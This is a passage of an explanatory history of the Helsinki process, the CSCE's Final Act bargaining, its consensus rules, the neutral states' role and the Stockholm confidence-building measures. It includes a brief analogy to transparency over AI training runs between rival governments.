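# The Helsinki process and the Stockholm confidence-building measures, and what a similar standing forum for AI would involve

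## What were the Helsinki process, the Stockholm measures and the OSCE?

The Helsinki process was a series of negotiations and review meetings that brought the two Cold War alliances and Europe's neutral states into a single forum. It began in November 1972 and was formally called the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). In 1975 its 35 participants signed the Helsinki Final Act, a long list of principles and promises, from the inviolability of frontiers to the reunion of families. In 1986 they adopted the Stockholm Document, which committed them to announce large military exercises in advance, admit foreign observers and accept inspectors. The CSCE had no permanent offices until the Cold War was ending. In 1995 it became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which now has 57 participating states.

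### Europe around 1970

NATO, led by the United States, and the Warsaw Pact, led by the Soviet Union, faced each other across a line that ran through Germany. No peace treaty had settled the Second World War there. Two German states had existed since 1949, the wartime allies disagreed about the status of Berlin, and West Germany had for years refused to recognise the East German government. The Soviet Union wanted the other European states to confirm the frontiers of 1945. Most NATO governments thought an all-European conference had little chance until the German question was closer to being settled, and the prospects improved only after Willy Brandt became West German chancellor in October 1969 and sought agreements with the East.

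The armies on either side of the line were enormous. Some years later, when little had changed except the quality of the weapons, the Swedish statesman Olof Palme (1982) told the United Nations in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* that the forces in Europe were the greatest concentration of military power in history. He expected even a conventional war there to be a catastrophe whoever won, and thought it would almost inevitably turn nuclear.

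Armies of that size hold exercises regularly, and an army gathering for an exercise looks much like one gathering for an invasion. Warsaw Pact troops held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968, then invaded it in August. A government that saw a build-up across the border could ignore it and risk being attacked unprepared, or mobilise and risk frightening a neighbour that was only exercising into mobilising too. NATO's planners counted this ambiguity about Soviet military activity among the main sources of instability in Europe.

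### Chronology

The Soviet Union proposed the idea of a conference long before one took place. According to the historical note in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986), the Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov proposed an all-European security treaty in 1954, with the United States only as an observer. Moscow and its allies put forward variations on the plan until 1969, when Finland offered to host a conference and invited the United States and Canada as well as the Europeans.

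| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1972 to 1973 | Diplomats hold preparatory talks near Helsinki and write the "Blue Book", which sets out the agenda and rules of procedure |
| July 1973 | Foreign ministers open the CSCE in Helsinki |
| September 1973 to July 1975 | Negotiators draft the text in Geneva |
| 1 August 1975 | The leaders of 35 states sign the Final Act in Helsinki |
| October 1977 to March 1978 | First review meeting, Belgrade |
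| November 1980 to September 1983 | Second review meeting, Madrid, which calls the Stockholm conference |
| January 1984 to September 1986 | Stockholm conference, which ends with the Stockholm Document |
| November 1986 to January 1989 | Third review meeting, Vienna |
| November 1990 | Charter of Paris |
| 1 January 1995 | The CSCE becomes the OSCE |

Some of these meetings were very long. The one in Madrid lasted almost three years. The Polish government imposed martial law during that time, and the delegates were still there in September 1983 when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The Stockholm Document is dated 19 September 1986, which the Madrid meeting had fixed as the last day of the Stockholm conference, but the delegates adopted it on 22 September. They needed more time, so they agreed to stop the clock in the conference hall on the evening of the 19th.

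### The participants and their promises

Of the 35 states that signed in 1975, 15 belonged to NATO and seven to the Warsaw Pact. The other 13 were neutral and non-aligned states such as Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia, along with Ireland, Spain in the last months of Franco's rule, the Holy See and three of Europe's smallest states. Albania refused to take part. Countries in the forum are usually called "participating states" because it began as a conference, and the OSCE has kept the term. All of them had equal standing, and a decision passed only if none objected, so even the smallest could hold one up. The number of participating states grew when the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke apart, and had reached 53 by the summer of 1995.

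The Final Act grouped its subjects in "baskets", of which the main three were security, economic and scientific co-operation, and humanitarian contacts. It was politically binding, meaning that governments accepted it as an obligation to each other, but not as a treaty enforceable in law. At the end of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), the leaders declared their determination to act on its provisions, but they also asked Finland to send the text to the United Nations as a document "not eligible for registration under Article 102" of the UN Charter. Article 102 requires UN members to register their treaties, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. The tenth of the Final Act's principles also distinguishes states' duties under international law, which they promised to "fulfil in good faith", from the Final Act, which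 they promised to "pay due regard to and implement".

The participating states chose a political text rather than a treaty partly because a treaty would have needed ratification by national parliaments. In the United States, that required two thirds of the Senate, where several members were already pressing President Gerald Ford to postpone the summit. The frontiers were probably the greater obstacle. A treaty that called Europe's borders inviolable would have come close to the German peace settlement that Western governments were unwilling to sign in 1975, and critics could have read it as legal acceptance of the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. A political text gave Moscow its sentence about frontiers and still let Western governments say they had recognised nothing new.

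The drawback was that a state had no court to go to if its neighbour broke a promise. It could complain and hope that the neighbour disliked hearing the complaint in front of 33 other governments, but it needed a meeting at which to do so.

### From conference to institution

An institutionalized forum has regular meetings, rules that everyone has accepted beforehand, and a permanent place to take a complaint. The Final Act provided the first two in a limited form. Its signatories agreed to meet in Belgrade in 1977, to let that meeting arrange later ones, to keep the conference's rules of procedure, and to rotate the venue among themselves. Between meetings the CSCE had no permanent office and no staff. The OSCE's *Helsinki Final Act signed twenty years ago today* (1995) describes the CSCE of 1975 to 1990 as an open-ended conference with periodic formal meetings. A government with a grievance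 in April 1978, a month after the Belgrade meeting closed, had to wait until November 1980 to raise it at the next full review.

The CSCE's *Charter of Paris for a New Europe* (1990), which the leaders of 34 states signed on 21 November, provided the permanent place. (There were 34 because Germany had reunited some weeks before.) Much of the text is celebratory. The signatories announced that the era of confrontation and division in Europe was over and committed themselves to democracy as their only system of government, which would have been unthinkable in 1975. The lasting part is near the end, where the Charter sets out arrangements for regular meetings. Foreign ministers would meet as a council at least once a year, and a committee of senior officials would prepare their meetings and carry out their decisions. Full review meetings would follow every two years and last no more than three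 months, much less time than the Madrid meeting had taken.

The leaders also founded three offices: a secretariat in Prague, a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna and an Office for Free Elections in Warsaw. The offices were tiny, with a planned staff of three directors and six officers in all, on loan from their governments, plus clerical and technical help. The Vienna centre mattered most for military affairs. Any state worried by a neighbour's unusual military activity could call a meeting of all participants there. The centre would also host a yearly review of how well states were keeping their promises on military openness, and collect the military data they exchanged.

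Yugoslavia chaired the first meetings of both the centre's governing committee and the senior officials, and by the following summer war had broken out there. Perrin de Brichambaut (2026), who was the OSCE's Secretary General from 2005 to 2011, sees the Charter as both the end of the Cold War and the start of a complicated effort to build new arrangements for co-operation. At their Budapest summit in 1994, leaders recognised that the CSCE was no longer simply a conference, renamed it the OSCE and made early warning, conflict prevention and crisis management its main work. They did not give it a founding treaty, and it still has no legal personality of its own. The organisation has been in deep crisis since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

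### Common security, a later name

Writers often describe all this as an example of common security, the idea that rivals who can destroy each other can be safe only together, not at each other's expense. They need not become friends or trust each other's motives. The International Peace Bureau's *Common Security Report 2022* says that nations can feel safe only when their counterparts do.

The term "common security" came into circulation through the Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, which Palme chaired. It began work in September 1980, when arms talks had stopped. Its members came from both alliances, neutral states and the developing world, and spoke for themselves, not their governments. Palme told the UN that no number of nuclear weapons protects a nation from a nuclear attack. Superiority therefore cannot make a nation secure, he argued, and even ideological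 enemies have to work together to avoid war: "They can survive only together." The commission adopted its report on 25 April 1982 and published it that year as *Common Security*. *Policies for Common Security* (1985), a book from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says the report brought a new term into the debate.

By then the Final Act was almost seven years old, so describing the Helsinki process as common security partly reads a later idea back into it. However, the signatories of 1975 had already recognised the "indivisibility of security in Europe" and the tie between each state's security and that of the whole continent, and Palme himself had signed for Sweden. Practice still differed from the commission's doctrine in important ways. The commission wanted common security to replace deterrence, but both alliances kept their deterrents throughout. Palme also wanted to abolish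 linkage, the habit of treating arms talks as a reward for an adversary's good behaviour. The CSCE depended on a linkage of its own, since NATO's members had agreed to a security conference only if it also covered human rights and human contacts. The governments took the more modest step of co-operating to make a war by mistake less likely, while they continued to arm.

### Showing forces and cutting them

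The instrument for this was the confidence-building measure, a step that shows a rival what a state's forces are doing without reducing them. If an army plans an autumn exercise with 30,000 soldiers, for example, the Final Act calls for its government to tell all the other participants at least 21 days ahead. The government gives the purpose of the exercise, the area, the expected dates, and the type and number of troops. It then holds the exercise as planned and keeps all its soldiers and tanks. Under a reduction treaty, the same government would have to get rid of any tanks above an agreed ceiling. Twenty-two states signed a treaty with such ceilings, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, on the sidelines of the Paris summit, according to the OSCE's history of the meeting.

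An announcement of troop movements can be useful even to a neighbour who assumes the worst, because intelligence officers can check the movements they see against the notice. If the two match, there is less reason for alarm, but an unannounced gathering of 30,000 soldiers is a warning.

However, the 1975 measures were weak. Governments described prior notice of exercises as voluntary, and it applied only to those with more than 25,000 troops. The Soviet Union was expected to announce only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which excluded most of its territory. Inviting observers was also optional, and the host decided how many could come and under what conditions. At Madrid the participants agreed that the next set of measures had to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to the whole of Europe as far as the Urals. Diplomats called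 these confidence- and security-building measures to distinguish them from the earlier ones, and the Stockholm Document contained the first set.

Talks on openness and talks on force cuts ran side by side for years. NATO had made talks on cutting forces in Central Europe a condition for the conference, and these opened in Vienna in 1973 and ended in 1989 without an agreement. The states could not agree on how many troops each side should have, or even how many it already had, but they agreed on advance notice of military exercises in 1975 and on inspections in 1986. They were therefore able to adopt openness measures before agreeing on cuts. The treaty that set ceilings on forces came only in 1990, after Soviet policy had changed, so the openness measures may not have led to the cuts.

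Governments that compete over advanced AI face a similar problem. A training run, the computation in which developers make an AI model from data, can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Outsiders may be able to see the data centre without knowing what its owners are training or what the result will be able to do. States that suspect each other of cheating would find it hard to negotiate a limit on such runs, much as troop cuts were hard to negotiate in the 1970s. This raises the question of whether rivals who distrust each other can show what they are doing before they agree to limit it.

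## How did rivals reach the bargain of 1975?

The promise to announce military exercises fills a few paragraphs of a text of about sixty pages. Governments accepted the text as a single package, which gave each of them something it wanted along with things it would have refused on their own. The work in Geneva alone took more than 400 delegates and 2,341 official meetings, according to Hakkarainen's *A State of Peace in Europe*, a history based largely on West German archives. Few had expected the talks to take so much work. Mario Alessi, an Italian delegate, recalled in an OSCE collection of interviews with negotiators that he had been told to expect two or three months and was still wearing summer clothes when his first Geneva winter came.

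### What each side wanted

The Soviet aims were the oldest. *Towards a Pan-European Security* (Hotta, 2026) traces them from Molotov's proposals of 1954 to the Budapest Appeal of March 1969, in which the Warsaw Pact dropped conditions that the West could never have accepted, such as the exclusion of the United States. The Pact now asked for Western recognition of the territorial and political status quo in Europe, and for guarantees against any attempt to change it by force. Later that year Soviet leaders suggested an agenda of only two items, a declaration renouncing force and better economic co-operation. Hotta concludes that they wanted a general declaration and no discussion of specifics.

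The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, also had personal reasons. Yuri Dubinin, one of his diplomats, told the OSCE about a 1971 working session where Brezhnev recalled how soldiers at the front had dreamed of climbing the Eiffel Tower and shouting that it was all over forever. Brezhnev also wanted Western trade and investment, and a summit at which he and the other leaders would sign the result. His East German allies wanted recognition. Moscow agreed in late 1969 that the United States and Canada could take part, provided East Germany attended on the same terms as West Germany.

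On the Western side, the nine members of the European Community met every morning in Geneva to agree a common line. They asked for practical improvements in the lives of people separated by the division of Europe, better access to news and books, and a statement of human rights. West Germany cared more about keeping borders open to change, because its declared goal was to reunite the country and it could not sign a text that made the frontiers of 1945 permanent. Italy had similar but smaller worries, because it was negotiating its own border with Yugoslavia and did not want to give Moscow a say in any future political union of Western Europe.

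The American government at first wanted mainly to protect its improving relations with Moscow and to keep its allies together. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, found the details of the frontier question "totally ridiculous", and told Brezhnev that Washington could accept any declaration of principles that West Germany could accept. American delegates often acted as go-betweens. In September 1973, according to a declassified report in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIX*, they urged compromise between the Soviet delegation, which wanted to start drafting final texts at once, and the European Community, which wanted to discuss substance first.

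### The price of admission

NATO's governments required the Soviet Union to accept a satisfactory agreement on West Berlin before the conference could open, because the city lay deep inside East Germany and traffic to it depended on Soviet goodwill. The four wartime allies signed one in September 1971. Moscow then refused to bring it into force until the West German parliament had approved the treaty that Brandt had signed in Moscow in August 1970. In that treaty West Germany renounced force and accepted the existing frontiers as inviolable, though in a separate letter it upheld its goal of German unity. Brandt had hoped from the start to use Soviet interest in a conference as leverage in these talks, as Hakkarainen shows. Parliament approved the eastern treaties in May 1972, the Berlin agreement took effect in June, and the preparatory talks for the conference began in November.

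NATO's other condition, talks on cutting troops, was less closely tied to the conference. In 1972 Brezhnev and President Richard Nixon agreed to hold these talks separately, so either negotiation could finish without the other succeeding.

These preliminaries had already given the Soviet Union much of what it had asked for by the time the drafting began. West Germany had accepted the frontiers, the two German states had normalised relations in a treaty of December 1972, and the United States recognised East Germany in 1974. Hotta asks why Moscow still insisted on a summit in Helsinki, and considers the question open. Moscow may have insisted partly because West Germany regarded their treaty as a working arrangement rather than a permanent settlement. A declaration signed by 35 states, including the United States, would have been harder to treat as provisional.

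Even the seating plan raised the German question. The Finnish hosts proposed to seat the Federal Republic of Germany under F and the German Democratic Republic under G, which would have made East Germany look like the only Germany present. The West German government won its allies' backing and threatened to stay away. The night before the opening session, the Finns printed new name cards in French, and the two delegations sat next to each other under A, for *Allemagne*.

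### What the package contained

The first basket opened with ten principles for relations between states.

| Principle | What the signatories promised, in brief |
|---|---|
| I. Sovereign equality | To respect each other's independence, political system and choice of alliances or neutrality |
| II. No threat or use of force | To make no attacks, threats or armed reprisals |
| III. Inviolability of frontiers | To assault no frontier in Europe and make no demand to seize another's territory |
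| IV. Territorial integrity | To occupy no one's territory, and to recognise no such occupation as legal |
| V. Peaceful settlement of disputes | To use negotiation, mediation, arbitration or courts |
| VI. Non-intervention in internal affairs | To refrain from armed intervention, coercion and support for violent subversion |
| VII. Human rights | To respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, among other rights |
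| VIII. Self-determination | To let peoples decide their own political status |
| IX. Co-operation among states | To work together as equals in all fields |
| X. Good faith | To fulfil obligations under international law |

The term "basket" came from the Swiss ambassador, who was reminded of a housewife sorting laundry by colour, according to *Heresy from Lesser Voices* in the London Review of Books. The first basket held the principles and the measures on military exercises and observers.

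In the second, on economics, science and the environment, governments promised to publish comparable trade statistics, let foreign firms open offices and help visiting businessmen find hotel rooms. The Soviet Union got less here than it might have hoped. The CSCE's text recognises the "beneficial effects" for trade of most-favoured-nation treatment, under which a country charges a trading partner no more than its lowest tariff, but does not require any country to grant it. For Western producers, the text includes a sentence against exports that disrupt their home markets.

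The third basket is the most detailed. States would deal with requests to reunite families "in a positive and humanitarian spirit", keep fees moderate, let refused applicants apply again, and not punish anyone for applying. They would look favourably on exit permits for people marrying abroad. Resident foreign journalists would get visas for repeated entry, and governments would not expel them for doing their jobs. The basket also covers newspapers, broadcasting, culture and schools. Much of the wording is soft, such as "will favourably consider", "make it their aim" and "express their intention". However, a foreign diplomat can ask about a specific refused exit permit more easily than about a general promise of goodwill.

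A shorter part dealt with the Mediterranean, and the last one with the follow-up meetings.

### Frontiers that could not be violated but could be changed

The Soviet delegation wanted a separate principle on frontiers, with no exceptions. West Germany did not oppose the principle, but wanted a sentence in it confirming that states could still change their frontiers peacefully and by agreement. A French draft of October 1973 included that sentence in the principle, and the two sides argued over it all winter.

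Dubinin told the OSCE how his delegation got the sentence back out of the frontier principle. The Soviets knew that NATO would reject the proposal if it came from them, so they recruited a young Spanish diplomat, Javier Rupérez. At a tense moment in the debate, a Soviet delegate threw a bunch of keys on the table as a signal. Rupérez then asked for the floor and suggested removing the sentence and leaving it unassigned until the delegates found another place for it. In the corridors the Soviets told everyone that they, too, were waiting for instructions from home. Dubinin told this story decades later and it flatters his own side, but the archives confirm the result. On 5 April 1974 the drafting committee registered the frontier principle without the sentence, which it put on a separate sheet of paper.

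That sheet said that frontiers could be changed "only in accordance with international law", by peaceful means and by agreement. West Germany's lawyers disliked almost everything about this. The word "only" turned a permission into a restriction. They thought any peaceful, agreed change was already lawful, but the wording made international law a further test. And because the sentence was separate from the principle that frontiers were inviolable, Moscow could claim that inviolability outweighed it.

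The allies were reluctant to reopen a registered text. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, who became West German foreign minister that May and had been born in what was now East Germany, told them that no government in Bonn could sign without a clear statement on peaceful change. In July Kissinger, just back from Moscow, gave him a new version he had scribbled down during his talks there. It dropped "only" and moved international law to the front of the sentence. In exchange, the sentence would go into the first principle, on sovereign equality, a placement the Soviets had said they could accept.

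Several contradictory Soviet versions followed in the autumn, and Hakkarainen thinks at least some of the confusion was deliberate. In February 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered a text without "only" but with the reference to international law directly after "changed". Bonn asked for an additional comma between the two, and Moscow agreed on 1 March. In the Final Act, the signatories accept that borders "can be changed, in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement". The added comma makes the legal phrase read as a description of such changes, when it might otherwise have been read as a third condition for them.

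Each side therefore got wording it had insisted on. The Soviet Union got a separate principle on frontiers that contained no exception, and West Germany got the exception, which was placed two principles earlier.

Historians and commentators disagree about what the bargain achieved. The Moscow Times' *How Russia Can Learn From Helsinki* (2015) holds that the Soviet Union got confirmation of its post-war borders, which was its aim in starting the process. Morgan (2018), in *The Final Act*, argues that the Final Act "established the rules for revising" the status quo, and rejects the common summary that the West ratified the borders in exchange for Eastern promises on human rights. The wording supports Morgan. Sadigbayli (2022), in *Codification of the inviolability of frontiers principle in the Helsinki Final Act*, likewise reads the principles as a ban on force and on one-sided changes, which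 leaves room for changes that everyone concerned accepts. But nobody in 1975 expected Moscow to agree to German unity, so it was reasonable for the Soviet Union to expect the borders to last, even though the text allowed them to change.

### Human rights and internal affairs

The Soviet Union tried to weaken the third basket in advance. In the autumn of 1973 Gromyko told the West German foreign minister that Moscow did not object to agreements on human contacts as long as they did not contradict sovereignty, non-interference and each country's own laws. A preamble with those conditions would have let a government cancel any promise in the basket by passing a law.

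In the summer of 1974, neutral diplomats helped the delegates settle this by spreading the disputed phrases across the document. In the preamble to the third basket, the delegates called only for respect for the ten principles as a whole, without mentioning domestic law or non-intervention. The Soviets got a reference in the first principle to each state's "right to determine its laws and regulations". The West got a promise in the tenth that states exercising that right "will conform with their legal obligations under international law". An East German official could therefore cite the first principle when refusing an exit permit, and a Western diplomat could cite the tenth in reply.

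The sixth principle, on non-intervention, and the seventh, on human rights, strike the same balance. Moscow valued non-intervention as a defence against criticism of how it treated its own citizens. But the text forbids intervention in the affairs of other participating states "regardless of their mutual relations", so it protects allies as well as adversaries. After invading Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union had claimed a right to intervene in socialist countries, which Western writers called the Brezhnev Doctrine. Morgan counts the rejection of that doctrine among the results of the Final Act. The seventh principle made human rights one of the standards by which governments would judge each other. It also confirms the right of individuals "to know and act upon" their rights.

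The Soviets wanted the principles ranked. When they negotiated a similar list with France in 1971, they asked for the inviolability of frontiers to come first, and the French refused. Gromyko and the French ambassador eventually sent Dubinin and a French colleague next door to find a compromise, and at about three in the morning Dubinin suggested replacing the numbers with dashes. The Final Act numbered its principles but added a closing statement that all ten are "of primary significance" and that each must be read in the light of the others. This was the best the Soviets could get for the frontiers, and it gave human rights the same rank.

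### The price of a summit

The 1973 rules left open whether leaders or only ministers would attend the final stage in Helsinki. Brezhnev badly wanted leaders there, and in April 1973 he had written to Brandt, Nixon and the French president asking for a summit that autumn. In February 1974 he complained to a West German envoy that nobody could solve all the petty things at once, and asked whether co-operating and not waging war would be enough as a first step.

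Western delegations in Geneva saw that Brezhnev's impatience gave them leverage. Their governments would not commit themselves to a summit until the results justified one, and they wanted those results largely in the third basket. Nixon kept this condition in July 1974, when he and Brezhnev favoured an early end to the conference. Kissinger then asked the allies for a list of eight or ten points that they needed. By September the European Community had identified its priorities in the third basket: family reunification, marriages and travel; foreign news and journalists' working conditions; and books and cultural exchange. On 2 December the negotiators agreed the text on reuniting families.

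A few days later Brezhnev met the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, at the château of Rambouillet, and the two announced that conditions were good for ending the conference with the summit Brezhnev wanted. By Dubinin's account Giscard overruled his own diplomats, who wanted to hold out for more, and other leaders soon followed him. The West's only remaining leverage was the date. Brezhnev proposed 30 June 1975, his partners preferred the second half of July, and delegations kept asking for concessions in the meantime.

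The Soviets thus had to accept the humanitarian third basket to get a summit, but some Western leaders did not press them hard on it. Brandt had once likened the conference to the cultural pages of a newspaper. His successor, Helmut Schmidt, privately told Brezhnev in October 1974 that he blamed over-ambitious diplomats for the trouble in the third basket and had ordered his own delegation to stop adding to it. Genscher thought the West should drop half its demands there. Mostly, mid-level diplomats in Geneva kept pressing those demands.

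### Why two bad deals can make a good one

Alessi said that offers in his committee usually took the form "I will not accept A until you accept B." Political scientists call this issue linkage. The table uses invented numbers to show why it can work. Each number is the value of an outcome to one side, compared with no agreement.

| Outcome | Value to the East | Value to the West |
|---|---:|---:|
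| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Frontier clauses only | +3 | −1 |
| Humanitarian clauses only | −1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

If the delegates vote on each proposal separately, the West rejects the one on frontiers because it would lose 1 point, and the East rejects the humanitarian clauses for the same reason. Either side can block a decision, so both proposals fail and everyone stays at zero. Adopted together, the proposals leave each side 2 points better off, even though neither has changed its mind about anything. The package works because each side cares more about what it gains than about what it gives up. It would fail if both cared most about the same issue.

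Another difficulty was that the Soviet Union got its statement on frontiers on the day of the signing, while the West had to wait for exit permits that officials might not issue. Suppose the East carries out only a share *p* of the humanitarian clauses, and its loss and the West's gain from them shrink in proportion. The East then gets 3 − *p*, which is always positive. The West gets 3*p* − 1, so it should sign only if it expects *p* to be more than one third. One way to raise *p* is a forum that meets again, where governments have to explain what they have done.

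Western governments had different priorities, and a coalition that bargains over a package loses strength as its members' demands are met. Once the text on families was ready, West Germany had most of what it wanted from the third basket and did little more there. French officials noted that they could no longer expect much help from Bonn in getting further concessions.

### Soviet doubts

Whether the Soviet Union gained from the bargain depended on how much the humanitarian clauses hurt it. If the −1 in the table had really been −4, the East would have lost by signing. Soviet officials were already arguing about this during the conference.

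Anatoly Chernyaev, deputy head of the International Department of the party's Central Committee, kept a diary that the National Security Archive has published in part as *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1973* (2013). He and his colleagues thought it was obviously in the Soviet interest to confine the conference to security and the recognition of East Germany. The editor, Svetlana Savranskaya, reports that in Central Committee discussions some leaders already saw the danger that Western governments and Soviet dissidents could use the third basket to challenge the system. Mikhail Suslov, the Politburo's chief ideologist, opposed any closer relations with the West. Brezhnev wanted détente more than he feared these consequences, and he prevailed.

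*Russia and Europe* (Kovalev, 1995), a memoir by the chief Soviet negotiator, describes how hard it was to get Moscow to accept concessions on human rights and information. Anatoly Kovalev presents the officials who favoured them as "renovationists" who helped to bring the idea of human rights into the Soviet Union. He wrote after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when having been a renovationist reflected well on an official, so his account of people's motives needs some caution. His delegation was also supervised. A KGB lieutenant-general worked with Dubinin on the consular questions in the third basket and, as Dubinin put it, naturally expressed the views of the KGB.

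von Saal (2014), in *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion*, finds that after the signing the Soviet leadership was certain of its success and underestimated what the clauses on rights could do. This fits with the earlier doubts. Some Soviet leaders had seen the risk, and the leadership as a whole judged it small. In terms of the table, they seem to have expected *p* to stay low, which was not a foolish expectation for a government that controlled its own borders, courts and newspapers.

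### When one dispute holds up the rest

Under linkage, nothing is final until everything is, so a government that cares about one sentence can delay all the others. West Germany did this for eleven months. In February 1975 its officials were ready to block the second reading of all ten principles until they got the wording they wanted on frontiers.

Smaller states could also gain by threatening to block the package. In the table, both blocs lose 2 points if the package fails, so a third state that gains nothing from either issue can demand almost anything that leaves each bloc less than 2 points worse off. Malta came close to this in the summer of 1975. It demanded a text on security in the Mediterranean, which the Americans feared would be aimed at their fleet there. In July, minutes before Gromyko was due to meet Kissinger, Dubinin persuaded the Maltese ambassador to reveal his fallback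 position, a few words about reducing armed forces in the region that did not mention the fleet. The two superpowers accepted this wording within the hour, and it is in the Final Act. Malta's prime minister had hoped for more and dismissed the ambassador.

A quarrel over Cyprus nearly did more damage. Turkey, whose troops had landed on the island in 1974, declared in March 1975 that Archbishop Makarios, the president of Cyprus, represented only its Greek community and could not sign for the whole country, and it made its approval of the Final Act depend on this point. On the night of 21 July, little more than a week before the leaders were due in Helsinki, the dispute was still holding up the entire sixty-page text, though it had nothing to do with German frontiers or Soviet exit permits. Makarios eventually came and signed.

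The governments had at least kept troop cuts, the hardest subject, out of the package. The Vienna talks on troop cuts ended in 1989 without an agreement, so if NATO's members had refused to sign the Final Act until reductions were agreed, they would still have been waiting then.

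## How could 35 states decide by consensus, and what did the neutral states do?

Malta and Turkey could hold up the Final Act in its last weeks because every participant had a veto. Delegates had agreed to this rule two years earlier, in the preparatory talks near Helsinki, and wrote it into the Blue Book, formally the CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), along with the other rules of the conference.

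### The rules of procedure

States took part "in conditions of full equality" and "outside military alliances". NATO governments and the nine members of the European Community still agreed on their positions beforehand, and Moscow kept most of its allies under tight control. But each government had its own seat and spoke for itself, and all working groups were open to every state.

The chair of the main committees passed to a different country every day, in French alphabetical order, starting from a letter drawn by lot. Foreign ministers also took turns, with a new chair for each meeting, even when they met twice in one day. Every state had the same veto, but they paid different shares of the costs. The Soviet Union, the United States and the four largest West European countries each paid 8.8 per cent, while Malta paid 0.2 per cent.

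The delegates defined consensus as the absence of any objection that a representative had expressed and "submitted by him as constituting an obstacle" to the decision. There was no vote, and silence counted as agreement, so no government had to voice approval of a text it disliked. A delegate could complain without blocking a decision, as long as he did not formally present his complaint as an obstacle. He could also have a reservation, or his own interpretation of the text, registered and sent to all the other delegates.

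Because the veto applied only to decisions, the Soviet Union could block a sentence about exit permits but could not stop another delegation from criticising how it handled them. At the Madrid review meeting, American delegates named 119 people in Warsaw Pact countries whose rights they said had been violated. That figure comes from *The Madrid CSCE Review Meeting* (1983), a report by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a body of American legislators and officials that monitored the Final Act.

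The rules themselves could change only by consensus, so any state that valued its veto could keep it.

### Why the great powers accepted a veto for everyone

Under simple majority voting, 18 of the 35 states could have made a decision. The 15 NATO members would have needed only three more votes, while the seven Warsaw Pact states would have needed 11 from the 13 states in neither alliance. The Soviet Union had no reason to join a forum with that rule, and the United States did not want 34 other governments voting on its fleet in the Mediterranean. A majority vote would also have achieved little, since no court could enforce the Final Act, and a promise about Soviet exit permits would matter only if the Soviet government had accepted it.

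The consensus rule seems to have made the neutral states more assertive than Moscow expected. *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, Bürgisser and Zala's collection of diplomatic documents from 15 countries, reprints a June 1973 despatch by Thomas Elliott, the British ambassador in Helsinki. Elliott noted that the Soviets could count on regular support from only six delegations. He thought neutral countries had much more incentive to press their own views than they would under majority voting. Soviet diplomats at first tried to settle matters privately with the Americans, French and West Germans, but the neutrals made it clear that they would not accept such deals between the big powers. Elliott plainly enjoyed watching the Soviets defend their domestic policies in detail against criticism from Liechtenstein, in front of all their allies.

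The main drawback of consensus was that it took a long time. The preparatory talks lasted 199 days. In 1980 diplomats set aside two or three weeks to prepare the Madrid meeting, needed more than nine, and still had no agreed agenda when it opened. To get an agenda, Western governments gave up a provision that would have guaranteed another review meeting after Madrid. Each meeting therefore had to agree by consensus to hold the next, and a single government could in principle have ended the process by refusing.

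Early objections also had lasting effects because, as Hakkarainen points out, the delegates in Geneva had to deal with every item on the Blue Book's agenda and couldn't go beyond it.

### How the neutral and non-aligned states worked

The CSCE's chairman changed every day, so none could steer the negotiations, and there was no permanent staff to draft compromises. Neither alliance liked to work from the other's text. This gave states outside both alliances an opportunity to draft the compromises. *Keine neutralen Vermittler* ("Not Neutral Mediators"; Gilde, 2011), a study based on Austrian and Finnish archives, counts nine states in this group: Austria, Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Malta, Cyprus, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The first five did most of the group's work.

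The neutral states hosted many of the meetings. Finland spent more than three years sounding out governments before the talks opened, and told them that taking part would not imply recognition of existing political circumstances in Europe. This helped Western governments negotiate with East Germany before they had recognised it. The neutral states also did much of the paperwork. In January 1973, Swiss diplomats sorted all the proposals into a single document, which made detailed discussion possible. Switzerland, Austria and Sweden then co-ordinated work on the security part of the agenda.

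When neither side would compromise, the neutral states would propose a text of their own. A delegate who had refused an adversary's wording for months could accept much the same words from Austria without seeming to give in. A complete text also allowed governments to stop haggling over single phrases and ask whether the whole was better than no agreement.

These states were not impartial. Most of them were Western in their politics and trade, and Elliott placed the Swiss, and sometimes the Austrians, to the right of NATO's centre. In June 1974 Swiss officials assumed that anything the group offered would match Western aims but that the East would be more likely to accept it. Adam Daniel Rotfeld, a Polish diplomat who later became foreign minister, nevertheless told Swissinfo that Switzerland had played a leading role in the group and presented itself as an "honest broker", especially on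 humanitarian questions. Finland had less freedom because it shared a long border with the Soviet Union, which had not recognised its neutrality. In the preparatory talks it stayed silent on most disputes and kept its distance from the other three neutrals.

The neutral states' help to others did not win them support for their own proposals. Switzerland's main project was a system for settling disputes between states through a mandatory procedure. The Soviet Union and France both opposed the word "mandatory", so the Swiss had to settle for a promise of further work after the conference.

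### Geneva, July 1974

By the summer of 1974, the Soviet demand to make the humanitarian basket subject to domestic laws had stalled the Geneva talks. On 5 June, Swiss ministers and diplomats met in Bern and agreed that the negotiations were in crisis. They considered suspending the conference for three months or more, or proposing a package deal. Some thought Switzerland should keep its autonomy and avoid forming a neutral bloc, while others answered that the neutral and non-aligned states already worked together better than the European Community did.

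Finland suggested moving the reference to domestic laws out of the humanitarian basket and into the principle on non-intervention. A memorandum of the Department of State (1974) shows that this proposal, which appeared to be Finland's own, came from talks between Kissinger and Gromyko. In Damascus on 28 May, Kissinger told Gromyko that the Finns had introduced "the proposal that we talked about in Cyprus". Gromyko did not think they had done so yet. Kissinger said he gathered that the tactics had been worked out in Washington.

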